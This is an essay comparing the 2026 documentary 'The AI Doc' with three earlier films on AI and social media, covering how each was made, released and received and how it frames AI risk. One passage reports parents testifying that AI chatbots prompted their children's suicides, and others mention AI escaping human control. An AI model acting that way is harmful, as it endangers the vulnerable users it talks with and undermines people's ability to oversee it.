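# "The AI Doc" (2026) compared with earlier documentaries on AI risk

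## The four films and how they were made

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is an American documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, a Canadian who is about to become a father, asks more than 40 people what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world his child grows up in. "Apocaloptimist" is the film's word for someone who expects both great danger and great benefit from AI and believes people can still steer it.

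Two of the earlier films, Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) and Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019), are about AI, like *The AI Doc*, but were made before most people had used a program that could hold a conversation. Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* (2020) is about social media, where AI picks what each user sees next. Although its subject is less similar, it has much more personnel in common with *The AI Doc*. The two films share an editor, Davis Coombe, and both feature Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers of *The AI Doc*, traces his interest in AI to Harris and Orlowski's film. In Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, he calls social media "sort of like the baby AI".

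A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which these companies are trying to build, is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI kills very large numbers of people, ends humanity or permanently takes control from it. Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do or are about to do, such as surveillance, biased decisions, deepfake abuse, lost jobs or strain on water and power.

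### How *The AI Doc* began

Kwan and his fellow producer Jonathan Wang made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won seven Academy Awards in March 2023. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan recalls that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted them the week after the ceremony to ask what they knew about AI. He doesn't name the men there, but on the podcast Harris hosts with Aza Raskin, he tells them that "you guys reached out to us" not long after ChatGPT came out, very probably referring to the same approach. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was the first large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) to reach a mass public.

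Harris and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology's effects on society. The film-makers already knew them. Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of the center's podcast during the pandemic, and the four met during the run of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, according to the podcast transcript *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. In January 2023 Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people working in AI and turned what they heard into a talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco, as Harris explains in StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*. Kwan sent the talk to Ted Tremper, a friend with a background in comedy and journalism. He told Tremper that social media companies had competed for people's attention and that AI companies would compete for intimacy. Tremper became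 a producer and did much of the film's research.

Harris and Raskin had been saying since their talk that AI needed its own *The Day After*, the 1983 television drama about nuclear war that left President Reagan greatly depressed, according to his diary. On the day the finished film reached Netflix, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) asked readers to share the film with five people and host a screening. Kwan and Wang describe the editorial arguments as their own team's, and the team interviewed people who disagree sharply with Harris. Still, Roher's search for answers on screen looks like one man starting from nothing, although the project began with two of the people he interviews.

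Roher's documentary *Navalny*, about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, won an Oscar at the same ceremony, and Kwan and Wang had met its makers during the awards season. Two of its producers, Shane Boris and Diane Becker, joined the new film. Roher at first refused to join. He told the audience after the premiere that his reaction was "absolutely fucking not" (Silverstein, 2026, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*). The producers told him the subject was too important to turn down. Even after starting, he thought he had made a grave mistake.

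### A planned year that became almost three

The producers wanted to make the film quickly. Harris remembers a plan of about nine months, and Daysha Broadway, the first of the two editors, was told about a year when she interviewed for the job. Harris says the work took two and a half years, and Kwan says three years passed between the first approach and the release. Wang says the early aim was to be first to market and wake people up, but each quick version turned out to omit something important or antagonise a group the film needed to reach.

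The size of the team added to this, since the five producers and two directors each had a different worry. Wang came to AI through its environmental cost, Becker pressed for women and a wider range of voices, and Boris feared that AI would strip wisdom out of human life. Kwan attributes the plain half of the title, *The AI Doc*, to the same process, since committees tend to produce generic titles. The team kept it because it was accessible, and added the odd subtitle to make the film feel distinctive.

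Tremper says he personally did background interviews with more than a hundred people, and Silverstein puts the team's total at roughly 140. The team also filmed more than 40 interviews, which account for part of the over 3,300 pages of transcript.

AI kept changing during production, so Tremper avoided breaking news and concentrated on things that would stay true for years, such as how developers build the models and what drives the companies to hurry. Some material still dated. In Boris FX's *The AI Doc*, an interview with both editors, Coombe describes an early sequence in which Roher asks a chatbot for a picture of a "poop monster" and goes from surprise to terror at the result. By the time the team had to settle the opening, everybody had done something similar, and the scene no longer worked. Broadway cut about 22 versions of the opening. Coombe worked on the film for 15 months. At the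 start of that period, the plan still included an animated film within the film about two futures, one where people get AI right and one where they do not. The team also had not yet filmed the chief executives of the frontier labs, who appear towards the end of the story because they joined late.

### Tyrell, and a co-director who is also the subject

Charlie Tyrell was known for his short documentaries. The best known is *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, an autobiographical film that, according to Sundance Collab's *Charlie Tyrell*, won a Canadian Screen Award as the year's best short documentary and made the shortlist for the 2019 Oscars. His shorts use stop-motion, in which animators move physical objects slightly between photographs. The producers hired Roher, who approached Tyrell. Both men are from Toronto and already knew each other.

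Tyrell's largest contribution was the animation. He worked with a stop-motion studio in Toronto, and the pace was slow enough to affect the editing. A day at the animation camera produced less than a second of film, so Coombe raised new ideas with him "gingerly". Sometimes the team had to cut a scene after its animation was finished. A model mountain built for a dropped passage now represents Roher's climb towards the chief executives. Broadway first mocked up the section on the race between AI companies with footage from the video game *Mario Kart*, but it ended up as a montage of news clips. Coombe says this was because jokes no longer suited that point in the story and the animation money was nearly gone. The team used no AI in its creative work, according to No Film School's *The AI Doc Breakdown*.

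Tyrell was also the director who stayed off screen. According to Wang, Roher stopped interviewees and made them explain themselves, while Tyrell watched for places where the story felt soulless and found a way to make it human. Both men were expecting a first child, and the babies were born a week apart, but the film follows Roher's family.

Tyrell and the editors discuss the complications of having one director as the main character with No Film School. According to the Boris FX interview, for example, Coombe approached Roher much as a screenwriter approaches a lead, asking what "Daniel" knows at the start and what he has to learn. Broadway treated him as the audience's stand-in and kept a collection of shots of him reacting. She concedes that some of the reactions are cheated but considers them real. Coombe says many come from other moments in the interview, though he thinks the best are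 genuine. A startled look from Roher is therefore weak evidence of how he took the answer before it. He was still afraid after the edit, though. "I'm really scared," he says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, six months after the film opened.

### The three earlier films

Chris Paine, known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) and its sequel, *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011), released *Do You Trust This Computer?* on 5 April 2018. It runs 78 minutes and covers subjects from military drones to automated news feeds full of falsehoods. Elon Musk, one of the interviewees, paid for it to stream free on Vimeo that first weekend. The famous AI systems of the time each did one job, such as recognising faces, steering cars or playing Go, so Paine's interviewees are extrapolating from those systems when they talk about a machine with general intelligence. OpenAI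 published the first of its GPT language models, the line that led to ChatGPT, two months after the film came out.

Before *iHuman*, the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei made *Drone* (2014), about the CIA's drone war. *iHuman* had its world premiere at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA) in November 2019. The 99-minute film is a European public-television co-production. IDFA lists Norwegian and Danish production companies and the broadcasters NRK, of Norway, and ARTE/ZDF, of France and Germany. Researchers already knew that language models could write passable paragraphs, but the AI that ordinary people encountered was mostly used for monitoring, sorting or recommending, and state surveillance and police algorithms are prominent in the film. Schei interviews Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who also appears in *The AI Doc*.

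Jeff Orlowski made two films about climate change, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, before the 94-minute *The Social Dilemma*. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020, in the same theatre, Raskin says, where *The AI Doc* opened six years later. Netflix released it on 9 September 2020 and calls it a "documentary-drama hybrid" because actors play out scenes between the interviews. The AI in the film ranks posts and videos to keep people looking at them. ChatGPT was still more than two years away, but billions of people already used the products the interviewees described. Viewers could therefore check much of the argument against their own phones, which gave Orlowski an advantage over Paine and Schei.

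### Release, reach and reception

Focus Features, part of Universal, opened *The AI Doc* in 786 North American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The film took $646,020 in its first weekend, about $820 a cinema, and $1,271,825 in total, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. The average cinema kept it for two weeks. It was released for paid digital viewing on 14 April and on the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to When to Stream's *THE AI DOC* (2026). It went to Netflix in the United States on 15 September for ten months, as announced in *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc'* (Moore, 2026).

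When the film was released on Netflix, the Center for Humane Technology said that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, but *The AI Doc* did not make Netflix's top ten English-language films for 14–20 September, as listed in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). The tenth-placed film had 2.2 million views that week, so *The AI Doc* had no more than that in its first six days. It was also missing from The Futon Critic's list for the following week. The ranking counts views worldwide, which puts a film with a release date only on the American service at a disadvantage.

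*The Social Dilemma* did far better on the same platform. Netflix told shareholders that 38 million member households would watch it in its first 28 days, according to Playback's *Netflix misses earnings and subs forecasts for Q3* (2020). The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder is the film's best-known voice, claims in *Awareness in Action* that it had more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries by 2025. These figures can't be compared directly with each other or with cinema takings, which measure ticket sales. Netflix's own two figures also measure different things, because in 2020 it counted a household once it had watched two minutes, and it now divides total hours watched by running time. The gap is still wide enough that *The Social Dilemma* almost certainly had a much larger early audience.

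Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*. In October 2026, Rotten Tomatoes had 49 favourable reviews and 8 unfavourable ones, or 86% positive, according to Apple TV's page for the film. That percentage doesn't measure how much critics liked the film. Their average mark was 7.4 out of 10, and Metacritic's weighted score, from ten critics, was 65 out of 100. One of the harshest reviews came from the linguist Emily Bender, whom Roher interviewed for the film. She dismisses it as "a vehicle for hype" in Muldowney and Bender (2026), *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*.

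*The Social Dilemma* won two Emmys from seven nominations. The Center for Humane Technology's piece of the same name quotes praise from the *New York Times*, which called the film "remarkably effective in sounding the alarm". Rahmanan (2020), in *Will 'The Social Dilemma' on Netflix finally cure us*, found the investigation poignant but doubted that it would change anyone's habits. Paine's film divided its reviewers. The *Los Angeles Times* credited it with "a scary case" in a headline, while Vice complained in its headline that the film "Taught Me Nothing About AI".

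| Film | First shown | Length | Distribution | Reach | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | 5 April 2018 | 78 min | Online, with a free weekend on Vimeo | Open to anyone online that weekend | Divided reviews |
| *iHuman* | 23 November 2019, IDFA | 99 min | Festivals; NRK and ARTE/ZDF | Festival and European television audiences | Selected for IDFA and ZagrebDox |
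| *The Social Dilemma* | January 2020, Sundance | 94 min | Netflix | 38 million households in 28 days (Netflix projection) | Two Emmys from seven nominations |
| *The AI Doc* | 27 January 2026, Sundance | 104 min | Focus Features; later Peacock and Netflix | $1.27 million in cinemas | 86% of 57 reviews positive; Metacritic 65 |

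## How each film frames the problem

Much of the argument about *The AI Doc* concerns how Roher and Tyrell defined the problem, explained its cause, judged those responsible and presented a remedy. The communication scholar Robert Entman identified these as the four parts of a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, so as to promote a particular view of these four things. In Entman's example, American reporters using the cold-war frame picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. Some frames lack one or more of the four parts, and Entman thought omissions could guide an audience as much as inclusions.

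### *The AI Doc*: from panic to a middle path

The film begins with Roher's interviewees explaining in plain language what AI is. Tremper assumed the audience had "zero knowledge of the subject matter", according to an Associated Press story in SHOOTonline, *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026). Nonfics reviewed the film favourably but found this part long and not very deep.

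The film then turns to alarming forecasts. Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school" (Tallerico, 2026, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*). Another interviewee compares people to ants, which we mostly leave alone but kill by the colony when we want to build a freeway. Roher and his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, are now expecting their first child, and Nonfics describes him going from cynicism to terror.

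Roher goes looking for people who can cheer him up, and they talk about cured diseases, a personal tutor for every student and a life without compulsory work. He admits that his film has swung like a pendulum. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, calls the film brilliant but thinks Roher gets "somewhat fooled" at this stage, before he listens to people worried about more ordinary harms. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) complains that Roher is late to reach the obvious economic objection to the optimists, that people without jobs still have to pay for things, and spends less time on it.

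Throughout the film, Roher asks his interviewees whether they would recommend having a child now. According to TheWrap, the pessimists say no and the chief executives of the AI companies say yes. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is less cheerful. As Nonfics summarises his answer, nobody knows where things are going, so people should do whatever they were going to do anyway.

Asking whether to have a baby helps lay viewers, who can't easily compare forecasts about AI, because each speaker has to turn a forecast into advice about somebody's life. The question is also a little artificial, since Lindy was pregnant during filming. A couple can decide whether to have a baby but not how fast companies build AI, so Roher's ending has to move from a family's decision to a public one.

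He gets there partly through his relatives. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he recounts breaking down on camera in front of his parents, who remind him that there has always been some threat of apocalypse. The Nazis deported his grandfather to Auschwitz at 14. He was the only one in his family to survive, and he came to Canada and raised children. Lindy says in voice-over, "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." The last step is a call for citizens to get involved, which Nonfics summarizes as "do your part" and TheWrap compares to the moral at the end of a *South Park* episode.

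"Apocaloptimist" is Roher's name for the position he reaches. "I believe it is both at the same time," he told the Associated Press, meaning the apocalypse and its opposite. He described the attitude to Toronto Life as "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". Few people would deny that a technology can be both dangerous and useful, so the position depends mostly on a further claim, that people still have enough control to steer AI towards the good. Roher's argument for this is largely moral. He thinks that calling ourselves powerless is the worst thing we could do, and he wants his son to have a life with problems worth solving. Those are reasons to try, but they don't show how likely we are to succeed. This is probably why F This Movie! (2026) says the film's optimism "never comes close to feeling earned".

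The film's look supports the same attitude. Tyrell used Roher's notebook drawings and stop-motion puppets because he wanted the film to be visibly handmade. In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, he says he wanted fingerprints on the puppets and small errors, partly as an antithesis to AI and the digital world. The drawings also show Roher's state of mind, flashing past during the panic attack with his parents. The visible handiwork conveys the value of people in a film about machines that might replace their work.

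Roher and Tyrell attribute the problem to a race between companies and between countries, and Nonfics reads the film as concluding that humans are the real concern. The blame is therefore shared among many parties. The film's remedy is public pressure, though it is less specific than its allies about what the public should demand.

### The earlier films

In Do You Trust This Computer?'s *Director's Statement*, written four months after the release, Paine said he wanted to explore "the shadow side of tech". The film surveys many technologies, and the Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case* finds only one common thread, the effort to build machines that copy human intuition and personality as well as physical skill. In the film, the danger comes from technical progress itself, which has gone beyond what the designers understand. Paine named autonomous weapons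 as the film's biggest concern and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls them weapons of mass destruction because one person with a small program could use them at scale.

Paine blames hardly anyone in *Do You Trust This Computer?* The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"* complains that he says little about Silicon Valley's lack of diversity or about an economic system that puts the wishes of tech titans like Musk ahead of ethics. The omission is awkward because Musk paid for the film's free release.

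Paine cuts clips from old science-fiction films between his interviews. Entman lists familiar cultural symbols among the ways to make information memorable, and the clips work this way because anyone who has watched a robot turn on its maker needs little further explanation. Their drawback is that they also suggest a story in which the machine wakes up and attacks. Orlowski uses the same symbol in *The Social Dilemma* to reject it. Harris says that people who think of AI see Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Terminator says "I'll be back", and Harris then says that people miss how AI "already runs today's world" (transcript, Scraps from the Loft, 2020).

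In *iHuman*, Schei asks who will control AI. Meredith Taylor's review for Filmuforia (2020) describes technology companies with ties to the defence industry, police algorithms that worsen existing biases, and software meant to identify future criminals early in life. Schei's interviewees include the human rights lawyer Philip Alston and Salil Shetty of Amnesty International, so the film's moral judgment is based on rights and the abuse of power. Between interviews, computer graphics show a shape-shifting structure that develops by itself and becomes more autonomous.

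The graphics show AI as a being that grows on its own, which conflicts with the film's politics. If the problem is that police forces and companies hold too much power, voters and courts could take some of it back, but a being that grows on its own would escape the companies' control too. Taylor compares AI to a child whose parents can't control everything it does and who will one day be in charge. In *The AI Doc*, the child is a real baby, and the adults are responsible for what happens to him. Taylor took some hope from *iHuman* because AI has made people re-examine what it means to be human, but that falls short of a remedy.

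*The Social Dilemma* has the clearest frame of the four. An interviewer asks former employees of Google, Facebook and Twitter what the problem is, and they struggle to answer. Harris then proposes that addiction, false news, polarisation and election hacking have a single source. That source is a business model in which advertisers pay for services that users get free, so the companies earn more the longer people stay on the screen and the better the software predicts what will keep them there. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier refines this, saying that the product is the "gradual, slight, imperceptible change" in what people do and think. Lynn Fox, who worked at Apple, Google and Twitter, says there is "no one bad guy".

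Orlowski shows the mechanism through actors. Ben, a teenager, accepts a bet that he can leave his phone alone for a week. Vincent Kartheiser plays three men at a console who represent the algorithm, one for each goal that Harris attributes to technology companies: engagement, growth and advertising. When Ben stops scrolling, they calculate a 92.3% chance that news of a girl he used to follow, and of her new friend, will bring him back, and it does. They sell his attention to advertisers for a few cents at a time and feed him videos from a made-up political movement, and he ends up at a rally where the police detain him.

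These scenes make an invisible process easy to follow, but the percentages are fictional and the men at the console have motives. Justin Rosenstein, who co-invented Facebook's like button, says in the film that talking about "an AI" is a metaphor for rooms full of computers running many programs. An algorithm that maximises viewing time can harm Ben without wishing to, and most of the interviewees say so. The NESS's *Review of The Social Dilemma* (2020) finds the film useful but warns that its narrative, like that of any documentary, is a choice that simplifies reality and often pushes viewers to a conclusion.

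| Film | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Machines are getting beyond human control, above all as weapons | Technical progress outruns understanding | Little blame for anyone | Stay aware and keep technology serving the common good |
| *iHuman* | AI gives states and companies power over people | Concentrated control, and a technology that develops by itself | Surveillance and biased policing violate rights | Reflection on what it means to be human |
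| *The Social Dilemma* | Platforms manipulate their users and divide society | Advertising revenue depends on attention | The business model is wrong, though its builders meant well | Regulation, public pressure and changed habits |
| *The AI Doc* | AI might ruin or greatly improve a child's future | Companies and countries race each other | Responsibility falls on everyone | Citizens steer AI between the extremes |

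### The false-balance objection

In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses Roher and Tyrell of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. She objects that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that AI will exterminate humanity and whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She argues that no evidence supports the predictions of extinction, and quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. She also argues that viewers never learn enough about the people making these predictions to discount them. For example, they aren't told that Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre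 by airstrike, or that Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, has called for a 20-year pause.

Her complaint about missing background is fair, because someone deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky would want to know what he recommends. But a person who sincerely believes the forecast would likely propose a drastic remedy, and proposing one doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

The premise about evidence is much weaker. Nobody has observed what happens when a superhuman AI arrives, so both sides have to rely on arguments and on the behaviour of present systems. Some of the arguments are poor. Collier's *More Was Possible* finds that Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares is full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that are never fully explained. But a bad argument for a danger isn't evidence of safety, and worry about catastrophic risk extends well beyond Yudkowsky,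 including to Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and also appears in *The AI Doc*. Experts disagree on this question, and a film that gave only one answer would mislead people. Silva's demand for extraordinary evidence applies just as well to the optimists who promise Roher an end to work.

Weiss-Blatt also criticizes the film both for treating unequal views as equal and for giving alarmists "disproportionate authority". These criticisms don't fit together very well, because equal treatment and a tilt towards one side are different faults, and an editor would correct them differently.

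TheWrap's critic objects to how the film treats the people who run AI companies. He says it "lends equal credence to both sides" without dealing with these executives' enormous conflict of interest. They do gain financially if people adopt AI quickly. Their hopes may still be right, but their claims need more checking than those of someone with no financial stake, and many reviewers thought Roher's questions were too gentle. The evidence also strongly supports the view that AI already hurts people. According to POV Magazine, parents in the film testify that their children killed themselves after prompting by AI. No forecast could outweigh that, and it doesn't fit easily into a film that alternates between doom and hope. Tallerico says the film gives such harms too little time.

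He also thinks Roher questions the optimists too gently about class and wealth. Access to the digital tutors and doctors would depend on prices, ownership and politics, and technical expertise gives engineers no special authority on who will be able to afford them.

Entman's account of American news before the 1991 Gulf War shows how coverage can be balanced within a frame that excludes other views. The news gave space to a real dispute between going to war at once and trying sanctions first, with war likely later, but not to negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The balance in *The AI Doc* has the same problem, because Roher's pessimists and optimists mostly agree that AI will soon transform everything. Emily Bender, the linguist who called the film a vehicle for hype, rejects the terms of their dispute. According to the magazine Eye, she and Alex Hanna ask in their book why people supposedly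 concerned about humanity's future are rushing to build ever-larger, energy-hungry models when they could be working to cut carbon emissions. Bender appears in the film, but Entman distinguishes between including "scattered oppositional facts" and challenging the dominant frame.

This exclusion is more or less serious depending on which part of the shared premise one doubts. The claim that AI is powerful and improving quickly has held up well. Tyrell remembers that image generators in September 2023 produced dreamlike pictures of people with six fingers, and says such mistakes had become rare by the film's release. The claim that nobody can stop AI is a prediction about laws and choices, and progress in the technology doesn't prove it.

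The makers reply that they were teaching people how to think about AI and leaving the verdict to them. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, Roher calls the project a sort of "first date" with AI, and the producers hope audiences will leave the cinema wanting to talk. Tallerico accepts this and praises the film for raising awareness more than drawing conclusions. Slice of SciFi (2026) gave the film four stars out of five, but its reviewer thought Roher should have left the judgment open and that his optimistic ending didn't. The makers' reply is a good answer to anybody who wanted Roher to settle the extinction question, but a poor one to TheWrap, because beginners are the viewers least likely to notice a conflict of interest by themselves.

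### Whose view is it?

Weiss-Blatt's other main criticism is that the film gradually adopts Tristan Harris's view. She says Roher places Harris between the pessimists and the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and then ends with Harris's call to action and a QR code linking to a website. She doesn't think Harris belongs in the middle, and reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gave his Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction.

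If she is right about the grant, Harris's organisation works with one of the camps he appears to stand between, and viewers could reasonably want to know that. The grant would not show that the money influenced Roher. The Associated Press reports that Harris has no financial stake in the film's success. The institute's presence doesn't distinguish this film from its predecessors, since Paine featured it in 2018 and Schei interviewed its president, Max Tegmark.

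The similarity of ideas is better evidence of Harris's influence. Near the end of *The Social Dilemma*, Harris says technology is confusing because it is "simultaneous utopia… and dystopia", which is very close to what Roher means by apocaloptimism. He also says that the people running technology companies are "trapped by a business model". The diagnosis in *The AI Doc* is roughly the same, with a race in place of the business model. Many others hold similar views, and much of Roher's conclusion comes from his family, but Harris was making this argument six years earlier.

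Weiss-Blatt goes too far in one example. In the film, Roher mentions his father's cancer treatment and hopes AI might help, and Harris looks moved. Weiss-Blatt contrasts this scene with a 2023 interview in which, she says, Harris argued against looking to AI for help with cancer. But in the words she quotes, Harris says he would not have accepted a cure for his mother if the only way to get it would also make the world go extinct a year later. Almost anyone would agree with that, though whether such a trade exists is contentious.

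Favourable reviewers think the film is better for having Roher as its guide. Nonfics says first-person documentaries are usually self-serving but finds this one relatable, because most people share Roher's questions. In LatinaMedia.Co's *"The AI Doc" Wants Hope in the Age of Machines*, the reviewer says his approaching fatherhood gives the subject emotional weight. TheWrap's critic thought the close-ups of Roher showed a man making everyone's problem about himself. The personal approach has a clear advantage for an honest film-maker, because viewers can see that the conclusion is a frightened new father's and discount it accordingly. They can't do this with Harris if they don't know who he is.

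### What viewers should do, and what they take away

Orlowski's interviewees ask for the most specific changes. Shoshana Zuboff, who studies surveillance capitalism, wants to outlaw markets that trade in predictions of human behaviour, as governments outlawed markets in human organs. Joe Toscano, who left Google over ethical concerns, wants to tax companies on the data they collect. The interviewees also advise viewers to turn off notifications and never accept a video that YouTube recommends. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt wants devices out of the bedroom at a fixed time each night, no social media before high school and a time budget that parents and children agree on. Lanier tells people to delete their accounts. He doesn't expect most of them to do it, but thinks a few people free of manipulation could start a better public conversation.

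Advice of this kind is harder to give about AI, because a person can get some benefit from quitting Instagram right away but can't opt out of a race between frontier labs. Paine hoped that viewers would stay aware, and he credited public outcry with helping to end Google's part in Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI for drone targeting. The Center for Humane Technology offers viewers of *The AI Doc* a discussion guide, a policy "roadmap" and a campaign to join, the Human Movement. Its seven principles include safety testing before release, legal liability for AI companies, a ban on designing AI to mimic humans and internationally agreed limits. Most of this resembles ordinary consumer protection and would make sense to someone who thought extinction very unlikely, which counts somewhat against Weiss-Blatt's picture of an organisation spreading panic.

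Experiments show that framing can change people's choices. In one that Entman describes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described it as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. But those subjects read a few sentences and answered at once, whereas a documentary lasts more than an hour and contains many competing messages, and its viewers bring their own opinions. Entman also warned that a frame found in a text doesn't necessarily influence the audience.

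The makers of *The AI Doc* offer anecdotes. Tremper says his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, watched the film and understood it. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), a panel after a screening in May discussed how society should build and regulate AI and who benefits. The producers wanted this kind of conversation, although a university had organised this one. Harris hoped the film would start "a movement that's the size of humanity", while the critic at F This Movie! thought its answer to what viewers could do about AI was "Nothing".

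## Access to the people building AI

Roher persuaded the heads of three frontier labs to give him interviews, and reviewers disagreed about how much they revealed. Access covers who agreed to appear, what post they held at the time and on what terms the film-maker could question them. Scrutiny means testing what they say through follow-up questions, evidence or other witnesses. Independence is the film-maker's freedom to reach a conclusion that the interviewees or funders would dislike. A film can have any of these without the others. A reporter can use leaked documents to scrutinise a company that won't respond to questions, and a director who spends a day with a chief executive may still record little beyond the company's usual publicity.

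### From 80 emails to three chief executives

Three weeks after the Oscars in March 2023, Ted Tremper sent more than 80 emails asking leaders in the AI industry to talk. Six people answered, according to the Associated Press story in SHOOTonline. After many off-the-record conversations, those six contacts led the team to the chief executives. Kwan told Focus Features that Tremper had in effect mapped where everyone in the industry stood, and had won people's trust "from the bottom all the way to the top".

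The three chief executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei's sister Daniela, also of Anthropic, took part too. Roher told Toronto Life that most of the chief executives said no at first, but Tremper "just kept circling back". Roher very probably filmed Altman more than a year before the film reached cinemas, because Altman says in his interview that he is expecting a child in March, and TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports that he became a parent in 2025.

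Roher also approached Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) calls the two other major AI laboratories. Zuckerberg declined. Silverstein writes that Musk declined too, but Roher says Musk agreed and then "ghosted us at the last minute". In a Vanity Fair interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Economy Is a 'Ponzi Scheme,' Says AI Doc Director*, Tyrell likewise says that Musk accepted while busy with Trump and then stopped replying. Becker and Tremper also describe nearly getting Musk to take part in The Business' *A human conversation with the producers of ‘The AI Doc’* (2026). These accounts are compatible, since agreeing and then not taking part amounts to declining.

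Roher and Tyrell started with plain questions about what AI is, why it is good, why it is bad and what people need to know. Roher's habit of stopping interviewees to make them explain themselves works well against jargon but less well against clear statements that are wrong or self-serving. That limits its use with chief executives, who are usually good at speaking clearly.

### Who spoke for the industry in the earlier films

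Musk is the star interviewee of *Do You Trust This Computer?* He ran Tesla and SpaceX at the time and had already left OpenAI, which he co-founded, so he could talk about AI largely as a critic. Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* also lists Shivon Zilis, whom it calls OpenAI's director, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's Watson. Ng and Ferrucci had left Google and IBM years earlier, so the film had fewer current insiders than the company names suggest. Paine also filmed in a handful of research labs, but Vice complains that viewers get only a few minutes in each, enough to meet a humanoid robot but not to explore its implications with the researchers.

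Musk's payment for the free opening weekend bears on the film's independence. Paying to show a film is less compromising than paying to make it, but that weekend's viewers still had their viewing paid for by one of the interviewees they had to judge. Musk was also easier to get in 2018 than when Roher asked, by which time he had an AI company of his own. Warning about an industry is more comfortable than answering for part of it, though this is only one case, and politics may explain his disappearance, as Tyrell implies.

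Schei says she spent nearly five years inside the industry for *iHuman*. Her best-placed interviewee was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and she also interviewed Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. A chief scientist can explain the systems better than most chief executives can, but has less say over when the company sells them. Neither man ran the police algorithms or state surveillance that Schei criticises, so her access to OpenAI helped her more in covering the future of AI than in covering the abuses that make up much of her film.

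It is unclear whether Sutskever gave Roher a new interview for *The AI Doc* or appears in older footage. Silverstein and the Associated Press leave him out when they name the film's leading interviewees. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, so in a new interview he could have talked about the company as an outsider, whereas older footage might only show what he thought while he worked there.

Orlowski relied mostly on people who had left the companies they criticised. They include Harris, Justin Rosenstein and former Pinterest president Tim Kendall. BroBible's *Facebook Rips Netflix Documentary ‘The Social Dilemma’ In Lengthy Blog Post* notes that several express regret about what they helped to build. Former employees know how the products came about and no longer answer to the companies, but they are less reliable on what their old colleagues are doing now.

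Facebook used this weakness in *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), a seven-point rebuttal that accuses Orlowski of leaving out current employees and relying on people who "haven’t been on the inside for many years". It also points out that Netflix uses an algorithm to decide which subscribers should see the film. Facebook's best example is a 2018 change to its News Feed, which began favouring exchanges between people over viral videos. Facebook says this cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. That counts against the idea that the company always maximises viewing time, though one decision tells us little about what its product teams usually did.

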